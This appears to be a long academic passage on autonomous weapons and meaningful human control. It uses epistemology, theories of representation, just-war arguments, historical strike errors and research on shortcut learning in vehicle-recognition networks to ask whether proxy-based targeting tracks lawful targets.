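Premise 2 treats reasons as facts, but several states declared, when they ratified Additional Protocol I, that a commander's decision must be judged on the information reasonably available at the time. If that information supplies the reasons, then a signature might be one of them, and a weapon that responds to signatures would be responding to reasons. However, a signature is a reason only because of what it indicates. A hot engine gives a commander no reason to fire once a scout has reported a school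 bus, but the engine-heat weapon would fire anyway. This weapon therefore does not respond to reasons even if evidence can supply them, though a weapon that could take the scout's report into account might.

Premise 3 is true of existing weapons, but the contrast in it is too sharp. An object's signature usually depends on what the object is, so a weapon whose behavior depends on the signature also depends indirectly on what the object is. People learn the temperature from a thermometer through the same kind of indirect connection. The question is which indirect connections are good enough, and premise 4 implies that none are.

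### Three ways for a proxy to be right

A sensor pattern could be said never to fail in two senses. In the weaker sense, no exception ever happens to occur, which could easily be true of a weapon used only four times. In the stronger sense, in any situation the weapon might meet, the pattern would be present if the object were a lawful target and absent if it were not. With a proxy that is reliable in the stronger sense, both restraint and engagement hold. If an army returned a requisitioned truck to its owner, for example, the pattern would vanish and the weapon would leave the truck alone. It is hard to see what control over the choice of target the commander would still lack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the machine to understand a reason in order to respond to it, though one could insist on that. So premise 4 is false as a universal claim.

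Engineers are unlikely to find such a pattern, because legal status can change without any physical change. The example still helps separate the objection that proxies sometimes fail from the objection that something is wrong even when they don't.

Suppose a proxy works by coincidence. One afternoon, everyone in a valley who owns a car is at a wedding, and the only vehicles on the road are five armoured ones. The commander, who doesn't know about the wedding, releases five weapons that target engine heat, and they destroy all five vehicles. The weapons made no errors, but if a guest had driven home early, one of the weapons could have hit the guest's car.

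Devitt describes a similar case of luck, but one that involves holding fire. A combatant in a tank is about to fire at a building when a data feed shows people walking in front of it. The enemy has hacked the feed and the people in it are fake, but by chance real civilians are walking past at that moment. Philosophers call this case and the story of the Wimbledon final Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published the first examples in 1963. Premise 4 is right about both. But the premise would be wrong if the commander had evacuated the valley and posted guards at each end. The weapons would detect the same heat and hit the same vehicles, but the guards would keep a car out, or at least warn the commander about it.

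A proxy can also work because of a stable mechanism. An air-defence radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, so it cannot work without sending them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a limited area for enemy radars, as an example of a weapon with a very narrow task. Unlike a tank's engine heat, the radar's pulses are how it threatens aircraft, and that threat is a large part of the reason for attacking it.

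Even so, the mechanism connects the pulses to a working radar, but not necessarily to an enemy one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes anti-radiation missiles, which generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot distinguish civilian sources from military ones. In an area with both, such missiles "predictably misbehave", and the article blames the people who used them there. A missile that homed in on the pulse pattern of one model of air-defence radar would do better. But it would still attack a radar whose crew had surrendered and left it running, or one that the commander's own side had bought from the same maker. The weapon responds to the fact that something is searching for aircraft, and the commander has to choose where and when to use it so that any radar it attacks belongs to the enemy and its crew has not surrendered.

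A narrower version of premise 4 fits all these cases. A weapon that depends on a correlate responds to the reason only to the extent that something maintains the correlation and would continue to maintain it in situations that could easily arise. This may be something in the weapon, in its surroundings or in the people supervising it. With this premise, the argument still counts against the engine-heat weapon on the mixed road and on the day of the wedding, but not against the weapon in the guarded valley, and so not against every weapon with a target profile.

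### Counterexamples to Nozick

Claims about what could easily happen again involve Nozick's conditionals, and philosophers have found many counterexamples to his theory. In one that Nozick raised himself, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her, so she would still believe it. Yet she surely knows he is well when she is looking at him. Nozick answered by holding the method fixed. If the grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would not think he was well. With a weapon, somebody has to decide what the method includes. If a supervisor would call off any attack on a bus, the heat sensor alone fails the restraint test, but the sensor and the supervisor together pass it.

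In Saul Kripke's counterexample to Nozick's theory, a driver is looking at a real red barn in a district full of fake barns, all of them white. If the building were not a barn, it might be a white fake, and the driver would still take it for a barn. But if it were not a red barn, the driver would not take it for one, because none of the fakes are red. On Nozick's theory, the driver therefore knows that there is a red barn there but not that there is a barn, which is absurd. The same could happen to a classifier that recognises the model and colour of vehicles, in a country where farmers drive old army lorries that they must paint white. Faced with a green army lorry, it would track "green army lorry" but not "army lorry". A tester who can choose the description can therefore make a weapon pass.

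Ernest Sosa's example suggests that the restraint test is also too strict. Someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. This looks like knowledge because the chute is dependable, but the person would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged. Similarly, suppose a missile hit a farmhouse that troops had occupied for weeks, and a drone crew had confirmed at launch that they were still there. The missile would have hit the house even if the troops had handed it back to its owner during the two-minute flight. The attack fails the restraint test, but it would be odd to call it uncontrolled.

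Sosa's alternative, which philosophers call safety, reverses the conditional. Applied to weapons, it says that if the weapon were to engage the object, the object would be a military objective (E □→ M). In ordinary logic this would be equivalent to restraint (¬M □→ ¬E), but the two subjunctive conditionals concern different situations. Restraint concerns the nearest situation in which the object is not a military objective, however remote, while safety concerns situations close to the actual one in which the weapon fires. The attack on the farmhouse is safe, since the troops could not easily have moved out in those two minutes. The engine-heat weapon is unsafe on the mixed road and safe in the empty desert. The counterexamples therefore weaken Nozick's definition of knowledge more than they weaken the verdicts on weapons.

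### What a detector detects

A network that outputs the word "tank" may have detected a tank or just a correlate of one. Which of these it has detected depends on what makes an internal state stand for one thing instead of another. Philosophers of mind have argued about this for decades, using a frog as an example.

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from a frog's eye fire when a small dark object moves across its view. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", because the objects that set them off in a pond are mostly insects. But a frog will also snap at a small pellet moved past it. In that case the signal is wrong if it means "fly", but correct if it means "small dark moving thing", since the object just happened not to be food.

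On the simplest theory, a signal stands for whatever regularly causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's signal, so it would stand for "fly or pellet" and would never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. But people do misrepresent things. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) gives the example of somebody taking a piece of rope for a snake.

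Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct cases, and not the other way round. A cow on a dark night may make people think "horse", but only because horses make them think "horse". Suppose a lorry carrying a long pipe triggers a classifier's "tank" output because its outline is like a tank's. Real tanks trigger the output through the same outline, so if the network stopped responding to that outline, neither would trigger it. Neither connection depends on the other, so by Fodor's test the output stands for the outline. For the frog, the test gives "small dark moving thing".

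Fred Dretske's 1986 article "Misrepresentation" relies on function instead. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea with a grandmother who has poor eyesight and says the cat is on the mat when it is the dog. Her word still means "cat" because its function is to indicate cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that most such theories take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts the approach to AI systems, which have no evolutionary history.

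According to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, the main objection to such accounts is that functions are too imprecise to settle what a state represents. The frogs that caught the most flies also snapped at small dark moving things, so selection fits both descriptions equally well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Training a network raises the same difficulty, because it adjusts the network until the outputs match the labels on a set of pictures. If every tank in those pictures has a certain outline and nothing else does, training favours "has that outline" as much as "is a tank".

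Dretske illustrated the problem with bacteria that live in water without oxygen and carry tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down towards the mud, away from the oxygen near the surface. If somebody moves them to the southern hemisphere, the magnets lead them up to their deaths. One could say that they are wrong about where the oxygen is, or that they are right about the direction of magnetic north. Dretske suggested that a system represents the distant thing rather than the nearby cue if it can detect that thing in several ways and can learn new ones. No fixed list of cues would then explain what sets off the signal, because the occasions would have only the distant thing in common.

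Engineers can decide that the output "tank" refers to tanks, so that a bus that triggers it counts as an error. This decision defines what an error is but does not reduce the number of errors, so it does not answer premise 4. Dretske's suggestion is more helpful because engineers could build what it describes. A system that uses outline, movement, tracks in the mud and radio traffic, and learns which of these to rely on, has a better claim to respond to tanks than one with a fixed profile. Even this system would respond only to tanks, not to whether a tank belongs to the enemy or its crew has surrendered.

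### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that even a weapon that always picked the right targets would have something wrong with it. They had in mind future machines that make moral decisions as well as human soldiers do. They argued that people who decide matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. One common theory holds that acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, and another that it requires regarding some consideration as counting in favour of the act. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, add that such states probably require consciousness.

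The requirement comes from a traditional rule that a state needs the right intention to go to war, as well as a just cause. Purves and colleagues extend the rule to what soldiers do in battle, using a thought experiment that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in full in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against an invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the fact that an act would hurt somebody as a reason against it. He follows orders well, attacks only combatants, and causes no excessive harm. Purves and colleagues think that anyone who is uneasy about sending him to war should be just as uneasy about sending a machine. They also imagine a racist who keeps to the rules of war but fights because he hates the invaders' ethnic group. In a gentler example, a man gives Mary flowers, which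 is generous if he wants to cheer her up but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous.

The sociopath is the human equivalent of a perfect proxy because his behaviour varies exactly as the law requires. If he still lacks something, it must be something other than tracking.

In *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, Wood (2018) replies that the argument confuses what makes a person good with what makes an act good. In Wood's view, a soldier's reasons matter in war only because they affect how the soldier acts. This seems to explain much of the unease about the sociopath. Most people would worry about what he might do if his orders were unlawful or nobody was watching, and the story removes that worry only by stipulation. A weapon that tracked the relevant reasons would not raise that worry.

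Dombrovszki also objects that the commander's intention may be enough in an army, since commanders give the orders and bear the responsibility. Another of Dombrovszki's objections is that driverless cars, too, will sometimes have to decide who lives, and few people want to ban them for that reason. Purves and colleagues had anticipated this comparison and answered that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal decisions, whereas autonomous weapons would make them all the time. Dombrovszki responds that combatants are legitimate targets, so only the accidental deaths of non-combatants should count, which makes the difference much smaller. This response assumes that killing a combatant needs no further justification, which Purves and colleagues dispute.

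Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, uses the same argument in favour of machines. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so it may be preferable to ordinary troops, who probably act for the right reasons but might not. Skerker and colleagues accept that the objection "cuts both ways" and that its success depends on why soldiers kill. There is little evidence on this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose view Schieman (2022) discusses, holds that machines need only improve on soldiers, and cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Those figures are troubling, but the survey measured attitudes, not the reasons troops had for firing.

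Purves and colleagues think other considerations can outweigh their objection, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes. They also accept that the objection applies to a future landmine that could pick out soldiers but not to an ordinary landmine, because the ordinary one does not select its targets. This is awkward because the future mine would spare civilians.

Skerker and colleagues now prefer a different argument. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to opponents who can understand the value of a human life, and that a machine cannot understand it because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. The argument concerns what an army owes the enemy soldiers it kills, so a commander with complete control over a weapon could still owe them something more.

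### Dependable performance

Reliabilists in the theory of knowledge think that a belief need only come from a reliable process to be in good standing, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Devitt thinks this standard suits weapons that contain neural networks, because people can test how often such a network is right even when they cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. One of Devitt's examples of a system that is reliable within a narrow task is Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships. Its criteria include whether a contact is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. Devitt's claim that only offensive weapons could meet these criteria is too confident, because missile-defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft that fitted their profiles.

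A system also has to be reliable at something in particular. As *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out, a rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. The engine-heat weapon reliably hits hot engines anywhere, but it reliably hits enemy armour only where there are few other hot engines. So reliabilists, like anyone who applies the tracking test, have to specify the surroundings before reaching a verdict.

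Another problem arises when the reliability has an unexpected source. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper watches the thermometer and adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. The man's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he can take no credit for that. Similarly, weapons that target engine heat would have a perfect record if a police chief secretly cleared the buses off the road whenever the weapons were in the air. The commander would not know that the record depended on the police chief, or that it would end if the chief stopped.

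Devitt's own proposal is stricter than plain reliabilism and draws on Sosa's work. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits because of that skill. If a gust of wind carries a skilfully shot arrow to the bullseye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Devitt would let an autonomous drone navigate using probabilities that it revised as evidence came in, but reliability alone would not be enough for lethal force. The drone would first need appropriate human input and what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, which is an apt belief together with an understanding of how that belief came about.

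A good average result can also hide who is harmed by the errors. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some autonomous weapons, but only on the condition that they redistribute risk fairly. A weapon might save more soldiers than the number of bus passengers it kills and still distribute risk unfairly.

### Soldiers also go by cues

Soldiers also have to infer a person's status from clothes, weapons, movements and places, so premise 3 is as true of soldiers as it is of autonomous weapons. If relying on correlates always ruled out responding to reasons, soldiers would not respond to reasons either, and no weapon they used would be under human control.

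Defenders of human judgement usually reply that people can notice when a cue has lost its meaning, look for evidence against their first impression, and explain themselves afterwards. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) similarly argues that soldiers try to infer from context whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, while a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns. But the record of human mistakes limits the strength of this reply.

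On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. It had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, a crew member thought he had picked up a military identification signal from it, and it did not answer warnings. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing inside a civilian air corridor, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators thought the crew had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the warning before he fired. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, had judged the same aircraft to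 be no threat.

In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship used something very like a target profile when they attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. According to General John Campbell's account of the military investigation, they were looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. When the coordinates led them to an empty field, they picked a large building nearby that roughly matched a description of the target. Their system later pointed to the correct building, but they kept to the description. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* uses the attack to argue for machines that store the coordinates of hospitals and refuse to fire there. Such a machine would probably have done better in Kunduz, and it would not have needed to understand what a hospital is.

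On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Intelligence reports had said that Islamic State would use a car of that kind for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers that the crew took for explosives seem to have held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the US Air Force, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things. He found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though only to someone who was looking for one. The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake more than two weeks later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

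Ramos's own story also fits badly with his conclusion. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by combining the reports and flagging contradictions, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close combat.

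These people all had the concepts of a civilian and a comrade. They erred because they fixed on a few cues and gave too little weight to everything else, much as a weapon with a fixed profile does. Explanation did not always help either, since the first official account of the Kabul strike was wrong. These cases undermine the claim that human understanding is a dependable safeguard.

But they do not show that the capacity is missing. Carlson reached the right answer about flight 655, and an officer on the *Vincennes* at least raised the right question. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, whose sniper team in Afghanistan was circled by a little girl herding goats. She was reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. A machine might have classed her as a lawful target, but the soldiers did not shoot her. They responded to the fact that she was a child,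 which no list of signs of hostile activity would have included. A weapon with a fixed profile cannot respond to a fact that its designers left out.

No one knows how often soldiers do this. Investigators write reports on attacks that went wrong, but a soldier who looks again and lowers the rifle usually leaves no record, so cases like these cannot give a rate. A fair comparison would require testing people and machines in the same situations, including some where the usual cues mislead, and counting the errors of both. Even equal error rates might not settle the matter, because a crew that misreads a radar screen makes one mistake, while a fault in a weapon's software is present in every copy. Devitt expects regulators to demand much higher competence from machines than from people for this reason.

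## What target-recognition networks learn to respond to

The designer of the engine-heat weapon chose heat as its proxy and can tell a commander so. A neural network's proxies result from its training rather than from a designer's choice, and its developers often discover them only afterwards, by experiment.

### How training selects features

A network that recognises vehicles is a long formula that turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each kind of vehicle. The formula contains adjustable numbers, often millions, called weights. Developers collect images, label each with the kind of vehicle it shows, and run them through the network. A loss function gives each result a penalty, which is small if the right label got a high score and large if it got a low one. The training program averages the penalties, calculates which way to change each weight so that the average falls, changes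 them all slightly, and repeats this thousands of times.

This procedure does not separate the vehicle from the rest of the picture, so if using the grass next to a tank lowers the average loss, training will strengthen the network's response to grass.

Suppose an army has 1,000 photographs, half of tanks and half of lorries, and the network can use only two features to tell them apart. One is whether the vehicle appears to have a gun barrel. This matches the label in 900 pictures, because branches hide some barrels and some lorries carry long pipes. The other is whether the background is sand or grass. This matches the label in 980 pictures, because the army photographed nearly all the tanks on a sandy range and nearly all the lorries at a grassy depot.

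Let v be +1 if there is a barrel and −1 if not, and let b be +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The network adds them up with a weight for each and answers "tank" if the total is positive. With the standard (logistic) loss, and if the two features go wrong independently of each other, training settles on

score = 2.2v + 3.9b

Each weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the feature is right, which are 900 to 100 for the barrel and 980 to 20 for the sand.

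| Features in use | Average loss in training | Accuracy on the army's pictures | Accuracy where ground and vehicle are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel only | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 0.098 | 98% | 50% |
| Both | 0.064 | 98% | 50% |

The background has the larger weight, so it determines the label whenever the two features indicate different labels. A lorry on sand with no barrel scores −2.2 + 3.9 = 1.7, so the network labels it a tank. On a desert road the network would label every vehicle a tank, and a weapon that relied on it would fail the restraint test with every lorry.

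Developers usually test a network on pictures they set aside at random before training. Here those pictures would come from the same range and depot as the training pictures, so the network would score about 98 per cent. A network that responded only to barrels would score 90 per cent and seem worse.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many failures of this kind as shortcuts, meaning rules that work on test data of the same sort as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other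 positions, because it had learned to classify them by position. Rules based on outline, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the original pictures equally well, so testing the network on more pictures of that sort could not have shown which rule it had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data rarely removes shortcuts, because a bigger collection usually contains the same correlations. The loss function makes the problem worse, because once a simple feature predicts most of the labels, a better feature can reduce the loss only slightly. In the tank example, the background alone brings the loss down to 0.098, and adding the barrel lowers it by only another 0.034.

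Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks use patterns that people cannot see as well as visible features such as sand. They measure how useful a feature is by the average of y·f(x), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the value of the feature in image x. By this measure the barrel scores 0.80 and the sand 0.96. Neither the measure nor the loss depends on whether people can see the feature.

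In their main experiment, the researchers slightly altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so that a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen class. A dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the network might now class it as a ship. They labelled that picture "ship" and trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures. The new network classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 per cent. What people could see in the training pictures had almost nothing to do with the labels, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns added by the alterations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

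This does not explain every error that a tiny alteration can cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of these errors involve no predictive pattern and result from blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the harder question of whether people would use the invisible patterns if they could recognise them. For a weapon, the answer should depend on where a pattern comes from. Unlike a pattern produced by the camera, one produced by the way armour plate reflects light would go wherever the tank goes.

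### Current vision models

Image recognition has improved much since then, but the background still affects accuracy. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object. They ranked how poorly each scene suited the pasted object by how far apart trained classifiers place the classes of the pasted and removed objects. They tested 35 models, including CLIP, which learned by matching pictures to captions. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower in the worst-matched scenes than in the best-matched ones. When they showed six of the models the scenes with no object pasted in, the models still identified the removed object 13.3 per cent of the time, choosing from 1,000 classes.

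These models do rely mainly on the object. They lose only 12 to 16 points when the object appears on a plain background instead of in the original photograph. Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal processing of one network and found errors in which many image patches indicated the right object, but the network lost this evidence when it combined the patches into one answer.

When a model is less accurate on unusual backgrounds, the background may not have caused the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid groups of similar patches from a CLIP model to see which ones its answers depended on. The background caused only 9.1 per cent of its errors on ImageNet, and 15.6 per cent when they deliberately varied the backgrounds. Confusion between similar things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, was far more common. But when they made the objects smaller,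 the background's share of the errors rose to between 28 and 51 per cent across 18 models. A drone that views vehicles from far away has much the same problem, because they take up little of the image. The error figures also exclude correct answers that relied on the background, as when CLIP identified a water ouzel in one picture from the water around it.

Models that answer questions about pictures can also be misled by incidental cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 of these cues from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, such as ski poles held by somebody who is only walking. They generated new pictures containing each cue and tested 15 models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All scored 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions. This gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only cues that had lowered at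 least one of three models' scores by 30 points or more. The test therefore measures how badly a cue can mislead a model, not how often this happens. As a rough guide to frequency, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its 11,225 errors to misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that models of this type infer an object's colour mainly from its surroundings, which is worrying in a system that might have to recognise a red cross.

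### Radar images with the vehicle removed

The best public evidence on how networks recognize military vehicles comes from synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) images. An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it flies and records the echoes, which a computer combines into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. SAR works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the pulses did not reach. The speckled echoes from the surrounding ground are called clutter.

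Researchers have mostly tested recognition on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that an American laboratory collected in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, several armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. In the standard test, networks train on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal, and they now correctly classify about 99 per cent of images taken from 15 degrees.

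Studies since 2004 have found that the background in these images helps identify the vehicle, even though all the vehicles stood on flat grassland. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) confirmed this with a modern network. Each image was 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, which left a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a network on these frames alone. The network identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time.

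Shaya then turned to ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle models in five different scenes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Surroundings blanked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre, so the position of the blank square might have helped identify them. A network given only that position scored 5.2 per cent, which rules out position as the main explanation.

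Each column describes a separately trained network. The high scores with the vehicle blanked out therefore show that the clutter contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not that a network given the whole image uses it, since the vehicle alone is almost sufficient. The bottom row is better evidence that networks use the clutter. Those networks were trained on two plain scenes and tested on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network without the surroundings scored 8 points higher, so the surroundings must have misled the one that had them.

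Even so, the background seems to explain only a small part of the failure in new scenes. The network without the surroundings also did worse, falling from 94.7 per cent in the training scenes to 30.8 per cent in new ones. Some of that drop may still be due to clutter, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fitted into a 45-pixel box, so more than two-thirds of the square was ground and shadow.

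More training on radar images did not appear to make a model rely less on clutter. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had first trained on about 180,000 SAR images. With the vehicle missing, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the main network. The two were about equal on whole images in the standard tests, so an army that compared them by those scores would not notice the difference.

Blanking out the background would not reveal every shortcut. In another experiment, Shaya trained networks on images from two angles, 45 degrees apart, but included 10 of the 40 vehicle types from only one angle. When shown those ten types from the other angle, the networks identified them correctly 9.0 per cent of the time. Networks that had never trained on any vehicle from that angle were right 22.4 per cent of the time. The networks trained on both angles assigned 89.5 per cent of the images to one of the other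 30 types, as if the angle ruled out the ten. A weapon with a similar gap in its library would label the vehicle as a more familiar type instead of reporting it as unknown.

### Dividing the credit between regions

To find out what a trained network uses, researchers keep its weights fixed and change the image. Shaya describes a study in which Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from a trained network's input images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent it reached when they removed the vehicle instead. Yet a network trained without most of the clutter can reach 98.5 per cent, so the earlier network seems to have relied on clutter it did not need. Part of the fall may have another cause, because a network can behave erratically on images with missing parts if it has not seen such images before.

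Swapping one background for another avoids that problem. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when the test vehicles had different clutter around them. A swap comes closest to the tracking test because it changes an irrelevant fact and keeps the relevant one, but testers can swap only the features they think of.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly, gives each region of the image a share of the credit for the network's score. Suppose the score for the right label is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only the vehicle, 6 with only the background and 8 with both. The vehicle adds 4 if it is revealed first and 2 if it is revealed second, which averages 3. The background adds 6 or 4, which averages 5, so it gets 62.5 per cent of the credit.

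In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to eight networks on MSTAR, dividing each image into the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. The clutter received between 27.1 and 49.7 per cent of the credit, depending on the network. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, and the vehicle received only 27.4 per cent of the credit in that network. In another network, the vehicle lowered the score for the correct label in the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground.

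Brightness was part of the cause. Li and colleagues found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness differed between vehicle types but was much the same in the training and test images. The brightness of the clutter therefore helped to identify the vehicle type.

A share such as 49.7 per cent is less precise than it looks, because researchers have to replace a "removed" region with something, and the shares depend on what they choose. Li and colleagues used faint random noise. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) uses a similar score and calls it a rough estimate. Attribution also scores only whole regions, so a large share for the vehicle would not show whether the network responds to the turret or to a bent mudguard on the one vehicle that the army had available.

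### Probing for concepts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare several methods that look for properties instead of regions. To use concept activation vectors, researchers collect images that contain a concept, such as a gun barrel, and images that do not. They find the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups, then check whether a shift in that direction changes the output. If it does, the network is sensitive to whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may not be the barrel. If most of the images with barrels also contain sand, the direction may represent sand, and the researchers could mistake sensitivity to sand for sensitivity to barrels.

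They also have to think of the concept first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) automates this step for models that link pictures and text, using captions and a language model to propose associations that nobody had listed. This widens the search, though no one can prove that a search has found everything.

Networks can also respond to the absence of a feature. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies images of skin lesions in which an irrelevant artefact appears with harmless lesions, so a network can treat its absence as a sign of cancer. The usual correction addresses only the artefact's presence, but one that also addressed its absence gave the highest average accuracy on images without the bias. A vehicle classifier could similarly learn to label lorries without roof racks as military, and a heat map of such a lorry would have no rack to highlight.

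### Remedies and their costs

In the sand example, the obvious remedy is to photograph tanks on grass and lorries on sand until the ground matches the label only half the time. Training then gives the ground no weight, and the network is right 90 per cent of the time on any ground. To get this better network, the developers have to accept a drop from 98 to 90 per cent on the army's original pictures.

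Yang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in a small vision-language model. After they trained it on generated pictures with misleading cues, its accuracy on real pictures with other misleading cues rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent. It had apparently learned something general about ignoring such cues, but its overall performance dropped by 14 per cent. A written warning to look out for misleading cues helped less, raising GPT-4o's accuracy on the generated pictures from 42.9 to 58.1 per cent.

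Li and colleagues randomly varied the brightness of the clutter in radar images so that it no longer indicated the vehicle type. The clutter then accounted for a smaller share of the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture. Size alone does not seem to help with photographs either. Agarwal and colleagues found that the background caused about a third of the errors that some of the largest CLIP models made on small objects. They suggest selecting training data more carefully, although the model with the highest share of background errors in their results had been trained on a curated collection.

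Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, trains a network on several environments and favours features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them. If sand goes with tanks at one base and with lorries at another, the method should discard it. But nothing in the method removes a cue that works at every base the army has photographed. Variety alone is not enough, since the surroundings still helped identify vehicles in ATRNet-STAR despite its five scenes. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons of remedies have had mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes does just as well.

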